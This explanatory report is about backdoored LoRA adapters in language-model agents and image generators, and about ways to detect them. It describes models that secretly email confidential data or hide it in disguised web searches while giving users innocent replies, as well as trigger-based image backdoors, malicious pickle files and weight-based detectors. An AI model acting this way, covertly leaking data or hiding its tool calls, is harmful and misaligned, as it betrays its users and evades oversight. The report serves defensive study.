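The backdoors in the earlier experiments changed what a model wrote, such as a label or an answer. Many models now run as agents, with software that lets them use tools such as email, web search or a command line. The model still produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and details such as a recipient and a message. The surrounding program detects the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model. An adapter that changes the text can therefore change what the program does.

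The leaking pharmaceutical assistant that Red Hat reproduced was an agent of this kind. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the original, which Kaplan built on a desktop computer to see how hard such an attack would be. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits if readers find the threat alarming.

### One exchange in the chat window and in the log

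In Kaplan's example, a researcher gives the assistant unpublished test results for a drug compound, labels them confidential, and asks for help writing a section on stability. The chat window shows a short three-point reply that notes the results and recommends another test before a review, but doesn't mention an email.

The computer's log of the same exchange has two more entries. The first is the model's private reasoning, which the chat program hides from the user. In it, the model identifies the results as proprietary and generates a plan to forward them quietly before answering. The second is a request to the email tool to send the compound's code, its test results and the project's name to an outside address. The researcher never typed this address, which the model learned in training. The email tool was again a dummy, so nothing left the computer.

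The visible answer was less useful than Kaplan's description, "genuinely helpful", suggests. The researcher asked for a section of a document and got three brief notes. When Red Hat gave the same prompt to the base model without the adapter, that model at least offered a template for the section. A user might notice the poor answer, but would probably blame the model's small size before suspecting theft.

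Kaplan trained the adapter on about 200 artificial examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. Red Hat gives a total of 270, of which 130 taught the model the leak and 45 taught it to send normal work emails. As with Lelle's filter, the clean examples help keep the backdoor hidden.

### How often such attacks work

Kaplan gives no success rate, and Red Hat's test was too small to establish one. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes larger tests on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights, connected to a command line. A request to download and install a popular code editor triggered the backdoor, and the model wrote a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The script was a harmless placeholder, but an attacker could have used malware.

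Dong and colleagues tried 100 rewordings of the request, because a real user wouldn't repeat the trigger exactly. With their most successful adapter, the malicious command was ready to run in 86% of cases, and the model never produced it in response to 100 unrelated commands. They made this adapter by adding a heavily poisoned adapter to the changes from an existing fine-tuned model, much as Liu and colleagues later did in *LoRATK*. Dong and colleagues' other attempts succeeded 23% to 64% of the time.

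In a second experiment, the user asked the agent to send a message declining a meeting, and the backdoored model wrote a phishing email with the attacker's link instead. A simpler method of poisoning put the link in 45% or 63% of the outputs, depending on the number of poisoned examples. The method that had reached 86% on the command line failed on email, possibly because the instructions for the email tool were longer.

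More recent work reports higher success rates. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained three models with 7 billion to 20 billion weights to make two tool calls, one to read stored information about the user and another to hide it in a web request that looked like a search. The triggers were one to five ordinary terms from a particular field, such as the name of a streaming program or a dementia drug. The models made both calls in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered queries, and their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%.

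On 5,000 queries without the trigger, the models leaked data at most 1.2% of the time. But these were general-purpose queries, and most probably had nothing to do with streaming or dementia care. Questions close to the trigger might activate the backdoor more often, as other RFC citations did in Lelle's experiment.

Zhang and Pei changed all the models' weights, so their figures don't show how well a low-rank adapter would work. Adapters can carry backdoors that affect agents' work, though. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to make five coding models insert malicious code into particular software projects while otherwise behaving normally.

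A disguised search also lets the attacker send text back to the model. Because the model treats the attacker's server as a source of information, this text can steer the conversation towards details the attacker doesn't yet have, such as the user's location. Zhang and Pei calculated how much information would leak over several turns instead of measuring it in real conversations, and their highest estimates assume that the user keeps answering.

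### What changes when a model can act

To get past Lelle's filter, an attacker had to send a message containing the secret phrase. The attacker in Kaplan's example never has to contact the researcher, who sets off the backdoor by doing ordinary work. But a common trigger is also easier for a tester to hit by accident. Someone who tried the pharmaceutical assistant on realistic but invented drug data would probably see the leak if they checked the tool calls as well as the answers.

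An agent's program may carry out a model's request before the user sees any reply, whereas someone who reads a model's bad medical advice can still question it before acting. If the request is to email data, nobody can recall the data once the email is sent.

Many companies run open models on their own computers, or through a provider they trust, to keep their data away from other firms. Kaplan points out that this gives no protection against a backdoor in the weights. Although local hosting prevents an outside provider from reading the prompts, the company's own software can still email them to a stranger when the model generates the tool call to do so.

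The programmer Simon Willison's well-known "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb says that an agent is dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. According to Kaplan, a backdoored agent needs only one outbound tool, because the untrusted part is already in the weights. Kaplan is right that the agent needs no untrusted input, but it still needs data worth stealing, which Kaplan's researcher supplied in the prompt. A company can therefore reduce the risk by restricting either the data an agent receives or the ways it can send data out.

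### Defences that work without knowing the trigger

Such restrictions work even if nobody suspects the adapter, as long as the surrounding program enforces them. Telling the model in its prompt not to email strangers is much weaker, because it relies on the backdoored model to follow the instruction.

An agent should have only the tools its job requires. Writing a section on stability doesn't require email, and the leak would have failed without an email tool. But the pharmaceutical assistant was also supposed to email colleagues, so its owner might want to keep the tool. The assistant could instead draft each email and let the researcher send it. The researcher would then have seen the outside address and the confidential results, although people who approve dozens of emails a day may stop reading them.

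Zhang and Pei recommend separating the permission to read stored data from the permission to send requests, so that an agent can't do both in one task without explicit approval. This would interrupt their attack, which begins by reading the user's stored profile. It would not have stopped Kaplan's attack, because the confidential data was already in the prompt.

A fixed list of allowed recipients fits Kaplan's example best. An email tool that accepted only the laboratory's own addresses would have rejected the stranger's address and still delivered Red Hat's control, an ordinary message to a colleague. The equivalent for web access, a list of approved sites, is harder to maintain for an agent whose job is to search the web, and it protects less if it includes a service where anyone can open an account.

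Blocking outbound network connections would have stopped the email only if the tool connected directly to an outside server. If it passed the message to the company's mail server, a firewall would have allowed the connection. Blocking is more useful against the attack by Dong and colleagues, because it prevents the agent from downloading a script from a blocked address.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, found that a backdoored agent could leak a secret despite a strict firewall, because the firewall left a basic network service open. Limiting that service to approved destinations stopped the leak. They also describe an OpenAI research agent with no malicious training that found the same kind of gap and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Network limits are therefore worth having even if no adapter is malicious.

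Red Hat's sample network rule restricts who may contact the model server but not where data may go, so it would not have stopped the email. The rule instead helps protect servers that accept new adapters while running. An intruder who can reach such a server could load a malicious adapter, use it, and remove it, leaving little trace. The server software in Red Hat's test has this kind of loading turned off by default, and Red Hat advises companies to keep it off and load only approved adapters at startup.

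A log can reveal a leak after it happens and help prevent the next one. It has to record each tool call with its recipient and contents, because the model's own account may omit the call. In Kaplan's example, a reviewer would have found a request for help with writing next to an email to an unknown address. False activations also leave entries. If an assistant handled 1,000 unrelated queries a day and leaked on 1.2% of them, the log would show about 12 unexplained requests daily.

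Kaplan argues that observing the model's actions is the only defence left when people can't trust or inspect the weights. This overstates the case for logs, since the list of recipients would have stopped the email before it was sent. Kaplan also gives no figures for how many leaks Origin's software catches or how many false alarms it raises. Automatic monitoring still seems promising. Haryati and Zychlinski report that *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that leak passwords and similar credentials after a chosen date, found that monitoring tool calls could catch the attack.

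These measures help less with Mada's coding models, which put the malicious code in the work the developer requested. That code may not send any unusual email or open any unusual connection until someone runs it, so the developer would have to find it by reviewing the code.

### Evidence of real attacks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case outside research of a backdoored adapter making an agent act against its user. Red Hat's evidence that the danger is "not a theoretical risk" is a laboratory reproduction with invented drug data. Zhang and Pei used artificial user profiles in an isolated system, and the agents in *SilentCall* sent their data to a storage location that didn't exist.

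Dong and colleagues looked for real cases by checking, on Hugging Face's advice, the projects reported on a vulnerability platform. They found no malicious adapters of this kind, but they searched before their paper appeared in February 2025 and covered only what people had reported. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government gives its country's AI developers a ready-made backdoor adapter and found none.

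People have found malicious model files on public sharing sites, but the documented cases that Haryati and Zychlinski cite involve ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also treats such malware separately from backdoors. Reports of "malicious models" on these sites are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of backdoored weights.

Security companies are preparing for attacks that use backdoored adapters against AI agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned data sets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before a company uses them.

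The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, notes that victims are reluctant to report it and that the most successful operations may never become public. A backdoored adapter would be especially easy to miss, because the user gets a normal answer and a company that keeps no record of tool calls may have nothing to investigate. But an attacker who uses a public sharing site leaves the adapter where anyone can download and study it until someone deletes it. Large-scale attacks would probably have been discovered by now, but a few aimed at particular companies might not have been.

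## Hidden triggers in image-model adapters

An image generator usually has no tools to misuse, so a backdoored adapter can only change the pictures it makes. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call MasqLoRA (Masquerade-LoRA) to build adapters that draw cars normally but produce something else, such as a cat, when the prompt says "cool car".

### How a prompt becomes a picture

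An adapter can change two main parts of a generator such as Stable Diffusion. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. In older models this network is a U-Net.

The prompt guides every step through layers called cross-attention. For a token with embedding h, each of these layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value:

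k = W_K h  and  v = W_V h

The token affects a region of the unfinished picture more strongly when its key k matches that region more closely, and its value v holds what it contributes there. An adapter that changes the text encoder gives the denoising network a different h for the same word. An adapter that changes cross-attention leaves h the same but changes its effect by replacing W_K with W_K + ΔW_K.

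MasqLoRA changes both the text encoder and the U-Net, which is also common among ordinary adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,224 public image adapters with detailed training records and found that about half had changed the text encoder. The paper is part of the UK AI Security Institute's research on screening for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

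### Giving a phrase another meaning

Lyu and colleagues tried the obvious way to build such a backdoor, which is to mix a few mislabelled pictures into the training data and train as usual. The attack worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL, a larger model. They attribute this to the similarity between the phrases "car" and "cool car", which have nearly the same embedding. The adapter has to learn very different responses to almost identical inputs, but its low rank leaves little capacity for both, and training on one response undoes the other.

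MasqLoRA gets around this by changing what the phrase means to the denoising network. Training moves the embedding of the trigger towards that of "cat" and away from that of "car". If T is the original text encoder and T′ the adapted one, the aim is

T′("cool car") ≈ T("cat")

The denoising network then receives almost the same numbers as it would for "cat", and the base model can already draw cats. Ordinary car pictures in the training data keep the plain word "car" working. But when Lyu and colleagues pushed the embedding too hard, requests for a car began to produce cats as well.

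### How well it works

The main test used a cat, a dog and a plane as targets. For each target, Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from "a photo of a cool car" and another 5,000 from "a photo of a car". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the triggered pictures showed the target. The attack success rate averaged 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

The table compares MasqLoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary poisoning and three earlier attacks: BadT2I, Personalization and EvilEdit. The earlier attacks alter the base model, so a victim would have to download a compromised model instead of a small adapter.

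| Method | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 0% | – | 32.36 | – |
| Adapter with ordinary poisoning | 5.4% | 15.54 | 32.26 | 0.117 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 15.97 | 31.42 | 0.118 |
| BadT2I | 75.2% | 16.56 | 28.45 | 0.148 |
| Personalization | 82.5% | 28.46 | 27.43 | 0.143 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3% | 16.31 | 28.31 | 0.135 |

The last three columns measure damage to pictures made without the trigger. FID compares a whole set of generated pictures with a reference set, and LPIPS compares pairs made from the same prompt and the same starting noise. Lower is better for both. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better. MasqLoRA scored less than one point below a clean adapter on CLIP. Its FID and LPIPS scores aren't comparable with those of the three base-model attacks, because Lyu and colleagues measured MasqLoRA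 against a clean adapter and the other attacks against the unmodified base model.

All 15,000 triggered pictures behind the 99.8% figure came from one short sentence, so the test shows that the attack works whatever the starting noise but gives little evidence about longer prompts. It would also miss any damage to how the model handles "cool" in other phrases.

*LoRango* (2026), a paper from another group that presents a competing attack, reports weaker results for MasqLoRA. The attack worked 90.3% of the time on SDXL, but on only 4 of 20 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 with FLUX, two newer models whose denoising networks are not U-Nets. Newer models matter more to today's users. Of 63,288 image adapters that Africa and colleagues collected from one large platform, about 69% were for FLUX and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

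The attack in *LoRango* worked on newer models too, succeeding on 19 of 20 pictures on Stable Diffusion 3 and 16 of 20 on FLUX. It needs two adapters. One adds a faint signal inside the denoising network, and the other makes two changes that cancel out unless that signal is present. On SDXL, the two adapters together changed the picture as intended 98.7% of the time, while each alone did so at most 3.4% of the time.

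Ordinary poisoning also failed in *Customization under Fire*, where it worked about 1% of the time at best. The merging method from *LoRATK*, which is very effective on language models, reached at most about 4%, the same rate at which clean adapters drew the intended brand. Image adapters may be harder to backdoor than language-model adapters, but both groups were presenting their own methods and had little reason to optimize the simpler ones.

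Lyu and colleagues also put backdoors into adapters for six art styles. Adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced nudity, gore or other disturbing pictures 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the style and the type of content. When they loaded four backdoored style adapters together, the attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. The attack still succeeded 91.6% of the time with four backdoored object adapters loaded together.

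### Activation words and hidden triggers

Many legitimate image adapters have activation words, so a strong response to one word is not evidence of a backdoor. *TokenScanner* includes a tool that looks for prompt tokens that trigger unusually strong responses from the model. Across 15 backdoors, the tool caught an average of 96% of triggered prompts, but it caught only 69% and 76% for two versions of MasqLoRA. *TokenScanner* attributes this to the adapters' activation words, which also produced strong responses and so made the trigger stand out less. That can't be the full explanation, because the tool caught every triggered prompt for two other backdoored adapters that also had activation words.

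A strange-looking word isn't suspicious either. Africa and colleagues found that 12.4% of the adapters with detailed records used a rare word such as "sks", which is often used to teach a model a new subject. Only 22 adapters combined a rare word with additional ordinary pictures meant to keep the rest of the output normal. Honest trainers use both techniques, so these adapters don't necessarily contain backdoors. The count also misses any backdoor triggered by a common word such as "cool".

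One popular style adapter on Civitai produces images that look like oil paintings when the prompt includes "bichu". The uploader lists the word, and people download the adapter for this effect. A test for conditional behaviour would still flag it, since the word changes the whole picture.

*Customization under Fire* made altered copies of this and other popular adapters that also responded to an undisclosed second word, a string resembling a password. With that word in the prompt, the copies drew sexual pictures 85% to 99% of the time, or bloody ones 90% to 100% of the time. Without it, they did so at most 6% of the time. Ordinary users would never type the string, but the uploader could use a site that prohibits such pictures to sell it to people who want them. An undisclosed word doesn't prove malice, because someone who trained an adapter on two cartoon characters might forget to list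 one of the names. A tester therefore has to see what the word produces.

Brand placement is harder to judge. In the same study, adapters put a Nike logo on clothes in 91% to 96% of pictures when the prompt included "sportswear" and the activation word, compared with 4% for clean adapters. Real sportswear often carries logos, so a user might notice nothing odd, and the uploader, if challenged, could call the logo a random error. If the download page had said "adds Nike logos to sportswear", the same file would be an honest adapter for mock-up advertisements. A reviewer therefore needs the uploader's description to tell whether the adapter is deceptive, because the weights and pictures aren't enough.

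### Who could be harmed

Drawing a cat instead of a car when a prompt contains "cool" does little harm, and users would soon notice it because the word is so common. The "high-quality" trigger is worse because many people add that phrase to their prompts. Someone who asks for a high-quality ink painting could get graphic violence, perhaps in an app that children use.

Hidden advertising or propaganda mainly affects the people who later see the pictures, and the user may spread it without knowing. *Customization under Fire* also tested adapters that added a fraudulent web address to pictures when the prompt contained a word such as "sexy". These worked 86% to 98% of the time. A viewer would have to type the address, so this is probably less effective than a link in an email. If the hidden picture shows a real person, that person is harmed too.

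Backdoors in image-model adapters are generally less serious than backdoors in agents, because someone usually looks at a picture before using it, while an agent's tool calls often go unchecked. The difference is smaller if software publishes pictures automatically, such as thousands of product images for an online shop. Some pictures are also illegal to make or possess, so the harm is done before anyone can reject them.

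Poisoned adapters could still reach many people. The researchers published lookalikes of popular adapters, and users downloaded them more than 100 times within 24 hours. The lookalikes were presumably clean, since the researchers kept their poisoned adapters private, but the test suggests that a copy can attract users quickly. The poisoned adapters passed the upload checks at Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese sharing site. Two of the backdoors still worked every time after five successive merges with other adapters.

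Turning down an adapter's strength can make a backdoor less reliable. For one adapter, three of the four backdoors worked about 90% of the time at full strength but almost never at half strength. However, this also weakens the style, and a user who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to do it.

### Checks that researchers have tried

Lyu and colleagues tested a way to detect their own backdoor, MasqLoRA, by measuring the similarity between "car" and "cool car" before and after loading an adapter. A clean adapter barely changed the similarity, while MasqLoRA made it collapse at the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the U-Net. The check avoids generating thousands of pictures, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Anyone else would have to guess which words to compare, and a harmless adapter that deliberately gives a familiar word a new meaning might cause a similar drop.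 The main version of *TokenScanner* avoids guessing by scanning the model's whole vocabulary.

*Customization under Fire* retrained PEFTGuard, a detector that Sun and colleagues developed for language-model adapters, on 200 clean and 200 poisoned image adapters. In a test on 50 of each, the best version caught every poisoned adapter but also flagged 16 clean ones, a false positive rate of 32%. When the poisoned adapters had targets that were absent from training, it flagged 22 clean ones, or 44%.

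A version that examined only the query matrices, which process the unfinished picture, detected nothing. This makes sense because the prompt enters cross-attention through the key and value matrices.

Other detectors have scored better, but on language models. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reported 100% accuracy on three language model families, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reported perfect separation on a small Qwen model. Neither method appears to have a published test on image adapters.

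The results may not carry over to image adapters, because the backdoor can be in a part that these detectors weren't designed to examine. Even some detectors made for image adapters have this problem. The one by Africa and colleagues perfectly separated 60 adapters with a hidden trigger from 60 that had learned the same subjects openly, but it examined only the U-Net. They didn't test it on changes to the text encoder, where MasqLoRA gives "cool car" its new meaning.

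## What a download page tells a user

Someone deciding whether to install an adapter usually starts with its download page. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes an adapter repository on Hugging Face whose two weight files ran commands as soon as a program loaded them in an unsafe way. The commands identified the user and the machine, read system files, and contacted outside servers. They also collected environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Ali, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, doesn't establish what the servers received, and the repository's name suggested it was a test. Even so, Ali advised anyone who had loaded the files to replace every secret the commands might have exposed. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May.

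### Files that run code

The files were in pickle, a format that Python programs use to save almost any kind of data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions the computer follows to rebuild the saved data. One instruction can fetch a function from the software on the computer, and another can run that function on inputs from the file. These instructions normally rebuild grids of numbers, but an attacker can use them to run any command before the model produces any text.

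Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a header that describes each grid of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions for the computer to run when the file is loaded. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit also judged the format safe, and it is now the default on Hugging Face. Many older files are still in pickle. Hugging Face built a tool that offers owners a safetensors copy of their model, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,596 of these offers and found that most owners ignored them.

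Choosing safetensors prevents the attack that Ali found, but not backdoors. The leak in Red Hat's pharmaceutical assistant came from the adapter's weights, which a safetensors file preserves exactly.

The format also protects only the weight file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a page that imitated an OpenAI release and had instructions to run a separate script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

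### Scan badges

Hugging Face scans each uploaded file and shows the result next to it. For pickle files, one scan lists the functions that the file would fetch and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. If a scan finds a problem, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the repository's owner to remove the file, which achieves little if the owner is the attacker. Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, is stricter. It normally allows downloads only of files with a clean scan, and it blocks older formats that can carry pickle code.

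A warning is a good reason to pick another adapter, although it isn't proof of malice. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model files is sometimes harmless.

A clean scan result is much weaker evidence than a warning. In March 2026, a file posing as a Qwen language model gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the file had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads, yet every scanner showed either "No issue" or "Queued". A careful visitor could have spotted it by its size, which was 10 kilobytes, while a real model of that design would need around 300 megabytes. Trail of Bits, the security company that published *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), had also uploaded a malicious test file that the site's scanners missed.

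A file with no badge may not have been scanned yet. None of these scans tests a model's output, so Lelle's backdoored adapter could pass them all even if every scan worked correctly.

### Names, signatures and hashes

A publisher's name is useful if the user knows the publisher from elsewhere and the account really belongs to that publisher. Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its account by showing that it controls a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that in 2022 only 199 of 6,243 organisations had done so. The fake OpenAI page had a plausible name and a description copied almost word for word from the original, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation.

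Publishers can also sign their changes to a repository with a private key, which lets others check that the key's holder made them. Jiang and colleagues found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Hugging Face points out that a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe. An attacker can sign a backdoored adapter, and so can an honest publisher who unknowingly merged in someone else's backdoor.

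A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Civitai's developer documentation page *model versions* lists several hashes for each file. If a colleague tested an adapter last month and wrote down its hash, a match shows that today's download is the same file. A match with the hash on the download page shows only that the file arrived intact, because an attacker who replaced the adapter would get a matching new hash on the page too.

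### Downloads, ratings and comments

Automated programs that fetch the same file repeatedly can produce a high download count, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) warns. Attackers can also inflate the count deliberately. The fake OpenAI page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits, and considers the figures almost certainly fake.

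Most models have too few likes for a user to learn much from the count. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 967,002 models at least six months old and 300 MiB in size, and only 66,909 of them had two or more likes. Adapter downloads are also concentrated, with the top tenth of repositories getting 94.2% of them in a snapshot that Kliukovkin cites.

A rare fault can go unnoticed even when a model has many real ratings. One popular image model on Civitai had 215,627 downloads, 13,828 thumbs up and 22 thumbs down, so about 6% of downloads led to a vote. If a hidden trigger spoiled the pictures of one downloader in 10,000, it would affect about 22 people, and at the same voting rate only one or two of them would leave a thumbs down.

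Comments are more informative than average ratings because people describe what went wrong. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* mentions a pornographic image adapter with 16,000 downloads and a five-star average. One user had commented that adding a common pose to the prompt broke the picture every time, and the maker apologised. The fault didn't show in the average rating because it depended on the prompt. The user found it only because people often ask for that pose, whereas nobody would enter a secret, password-like trigger by chance.

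### What the uploader supplies

The uploader writes the description and picks the sample images. These images show the adapter's best results, if the adapter really made them. The download page for the car adapter by Lyu and colleagues could have been filled with good, genuine sample pictures, because the adapter drew cars normally unless the prompt contained "cool car".

Pages vary widely in what they reveal about training. Of the image adapters that Africa and colleagues collected, 21% came with a detailed record of the training settings and images. Another 45% recorded only the base model, the length of training and one activation word. The difference depends mainly on which training program the maker used, so a thin record isn't suspicious. An attacker controls what the record contains, so even a detailed one offers little reassurance. A page that names a public data set is more helpful,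 because a wary user can train their own adapter on the same data.

Benchmark scores may be wrong. Nine of the 12 engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed had found models that did not perform as their makers claimed. Even a correct score is poor evidence of safety, since backdoored adapters in Lelle's experiments scored about as well as clean ones.

### How people choose

No published study appears to have examined how people choose adapters, so the nearest evidence concerns full models. The 12 engineers in the interviews came from a list of Hugging Face's most prolific contributors. Almost all considered popularity important, and they commonly picked models from leading technology companies. They would download a few candidates, adapt them to their own task and compare the results. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks. *What do we know about Hugging Face* (2024), a review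 of research on the site, also includes the claim that popularity influences selection more than maintenance or quality, but it cites only one interview study in support.

Wu and colleagues found that the most popular tenth of their 66,909 models had longer descriptions and more code examples than the least popular four fifths. A classifier using these and other features, such as file size, could rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and 85% when it was measured by likes.

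This doesn't show that people choose models for their descriptions. Large companies may write more and attract users for other reasons, and in 2022 the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face had no description. The study is also weak evidence about adapters because it left out repositories smaller than 300 MiB, and the median adapter for an eight-billion-weight language model is about half that size.

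Adapter users may well behave differently from the engineers. Someone looking for a drawing style can judge sample images at a glance and try several adapters in a few minutes, so the publisher's name probably matters less to them.

### Whether reputation is enough

The best argument for relying on reputation is that known attacks are rare. For *The Model Is the Malware*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference, Ali and Case loaded 145,000 models from three sites and monitored what each one did to the computer. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One had 108 downloads, the same number as the fake Qwen model. At that rate, someone who loaded 100 models from the collection at random, without precautions, would have had nearly a 3% chance of running at least one malicious model.

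A model that thousands of people have used for a year is surely safer than the average upload, because people don't choose models at random, and malware leaves traces on many computers that somebody eventually reports. Choosing the safetensors format removes most of the remaining danger from weight files.

But all this concerns malware. The monitoring looked for suspicious activity such as new network connections, which merely loading a backdoored adapter doesn't cause. Reputation is similarly limited, because even genuine likes reflect only what users have noticed. They will notice an adapter that crashes or draws hands badly, but not a backdoor that responds only to the name of one company's unreleased product.

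An attacker with a single target doesn't need a popular adapter. Few people want an adapter for a narrow professional task, so a low download count wouldn't look odd. An attacker could also take over a trusted account and inherit its reputation. Users can reduce this risk by turning on multi-factor authentication, as Hugging Face advises.

Reputation is good evidence about faults that many users would run into, but not about hidden ones. How much this limitation matters depends on what the adapter will be able to do.

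### The same choice for a hobbyist and a company

A hobbyist who wants a watercolour style can get most of what they need from the page. They should choose a safetensors file, refuse to run any script that comes with it, and read the recent comments. They needn't worry if the activation word isn't a real word, since *What Lurks Within* (2025) found that such words are common on Civitai. They will learn more from a dozen test prompts than from the download count. A hidden trigger might still occasionally spoil a picture, but the hobbyist would normally see that picture before anyone else did.

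Suppose a law firm wants an adapter that writes better contract summaries, for an assistant that can read client files and send email. A hidden trigger could make the assistant send a client's documents to a stranger, so 50,000 downloads and a five-star average should count for very little. The publisher's identity matters more, as long as the firm can confirm that the account is genuine and talk to the people behind it. An established company can explain how it trained the adapter, and it would risk its reputation by publishing a malicious one.

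If the firm goes ahead, Red Hat recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store and identifying each by its hash. A server that downloads its adapter from a public site every time it starts will pick up any change the publisher makes, even if nobody at the firm has approved it. Red Hat also advises testing an adapter on text that looks confidential and on prompts that shouldn't lead to any tool calls. The hash then identifies the exact file the firm tested and approved. Neither these tests nor a scan of the weights can rule out a secret trigger, so the firm should still restrict which files the assistant can read and whom it can email.

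The firm may do better to train its own adapter, since it already has years of contract summaries to train on. It would still have to trust the base model and whoever prepared the data, but an outsider would have to get poisoned examples past the firm's staff.

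## Detecting a backdoor from the adapter's weights

A test run reveals a backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger, but an examiner can inspect the adapter's weights without guessing the trigger or running a model they don't trust. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle describes one check that takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so a sharing site could apply it to every upload.

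A strong enough backdoor may stand out as a single direction in an adapter's weights. *TokenScanner* approximates the sum of the corrections from poisoned examples that share a trigger as −η(Σ δᵢ)hᵀ, which has rank 1 because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. An ordinary skill, such as summarising contracts, involves many different inputs and corrections, which should spread over more directions.

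Honest training can have the same effect on an adapter's weights as a backdoor, since an adapter with an activation word also ties a simple response to a simple cue. Nobody has found a pattern that all backdoored adapters share and all clean ones lack, so researchers train many adapters of both kinds and look for statistical differences.

### PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored, as a benchmark for detectors. The adapters sorted film reviews or news stories, answered questions, or followed general instructions. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular grammatical structure and a biblical writing style.

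PEFTGuard is a neural network that detects backdoors from an adapter's weight updates. In the main tests, it used the updates to the query and value attention matrices in each layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the input consists of 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. The first part of the network condenses these numbers, and the rest classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. PEFTGuard uses the product BA rather than the two thin matrices B and A, so the input has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. Two files with different thin matrices but the same product produce the same model, and PEFTGuard receives the same input for both.

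Across 11 combinations of data set and trigger on Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard correctly classified between 98.3% and 100% of adapters it had not seen in training. An earlier detector, MNTD, reached 88% accuracy on film-review adapters for a smaller model and 51%, about the same as guessing, on instruction-following adapters. PEFTGuard's best results on the same tasks were 99% and 100%. In one test, PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters.

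Those tests used the same kind of backdoor as the training set. A real attacker may use a different kind, so Sun and colleagues also trained PEFTGuard on news adapters with one type of trigger and tested it on the others. The table gives its accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| Trigger in training | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on grammar | Tested on biblical style |
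|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Rare word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Grammar | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With one exception, PEFTGuard's accuracy on unfamiliar triggers was little or no better than guessing, but accuracy overstates the failure. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored adapter a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The version trained on fixed sentences had an AUC of 0.965 on the biblical style, even though its accuracy was only 64%. It usually scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones, but the threshold it had learned for separating them was wrong. Someone with a single suspicious adapter would have no way to correct that threshold.

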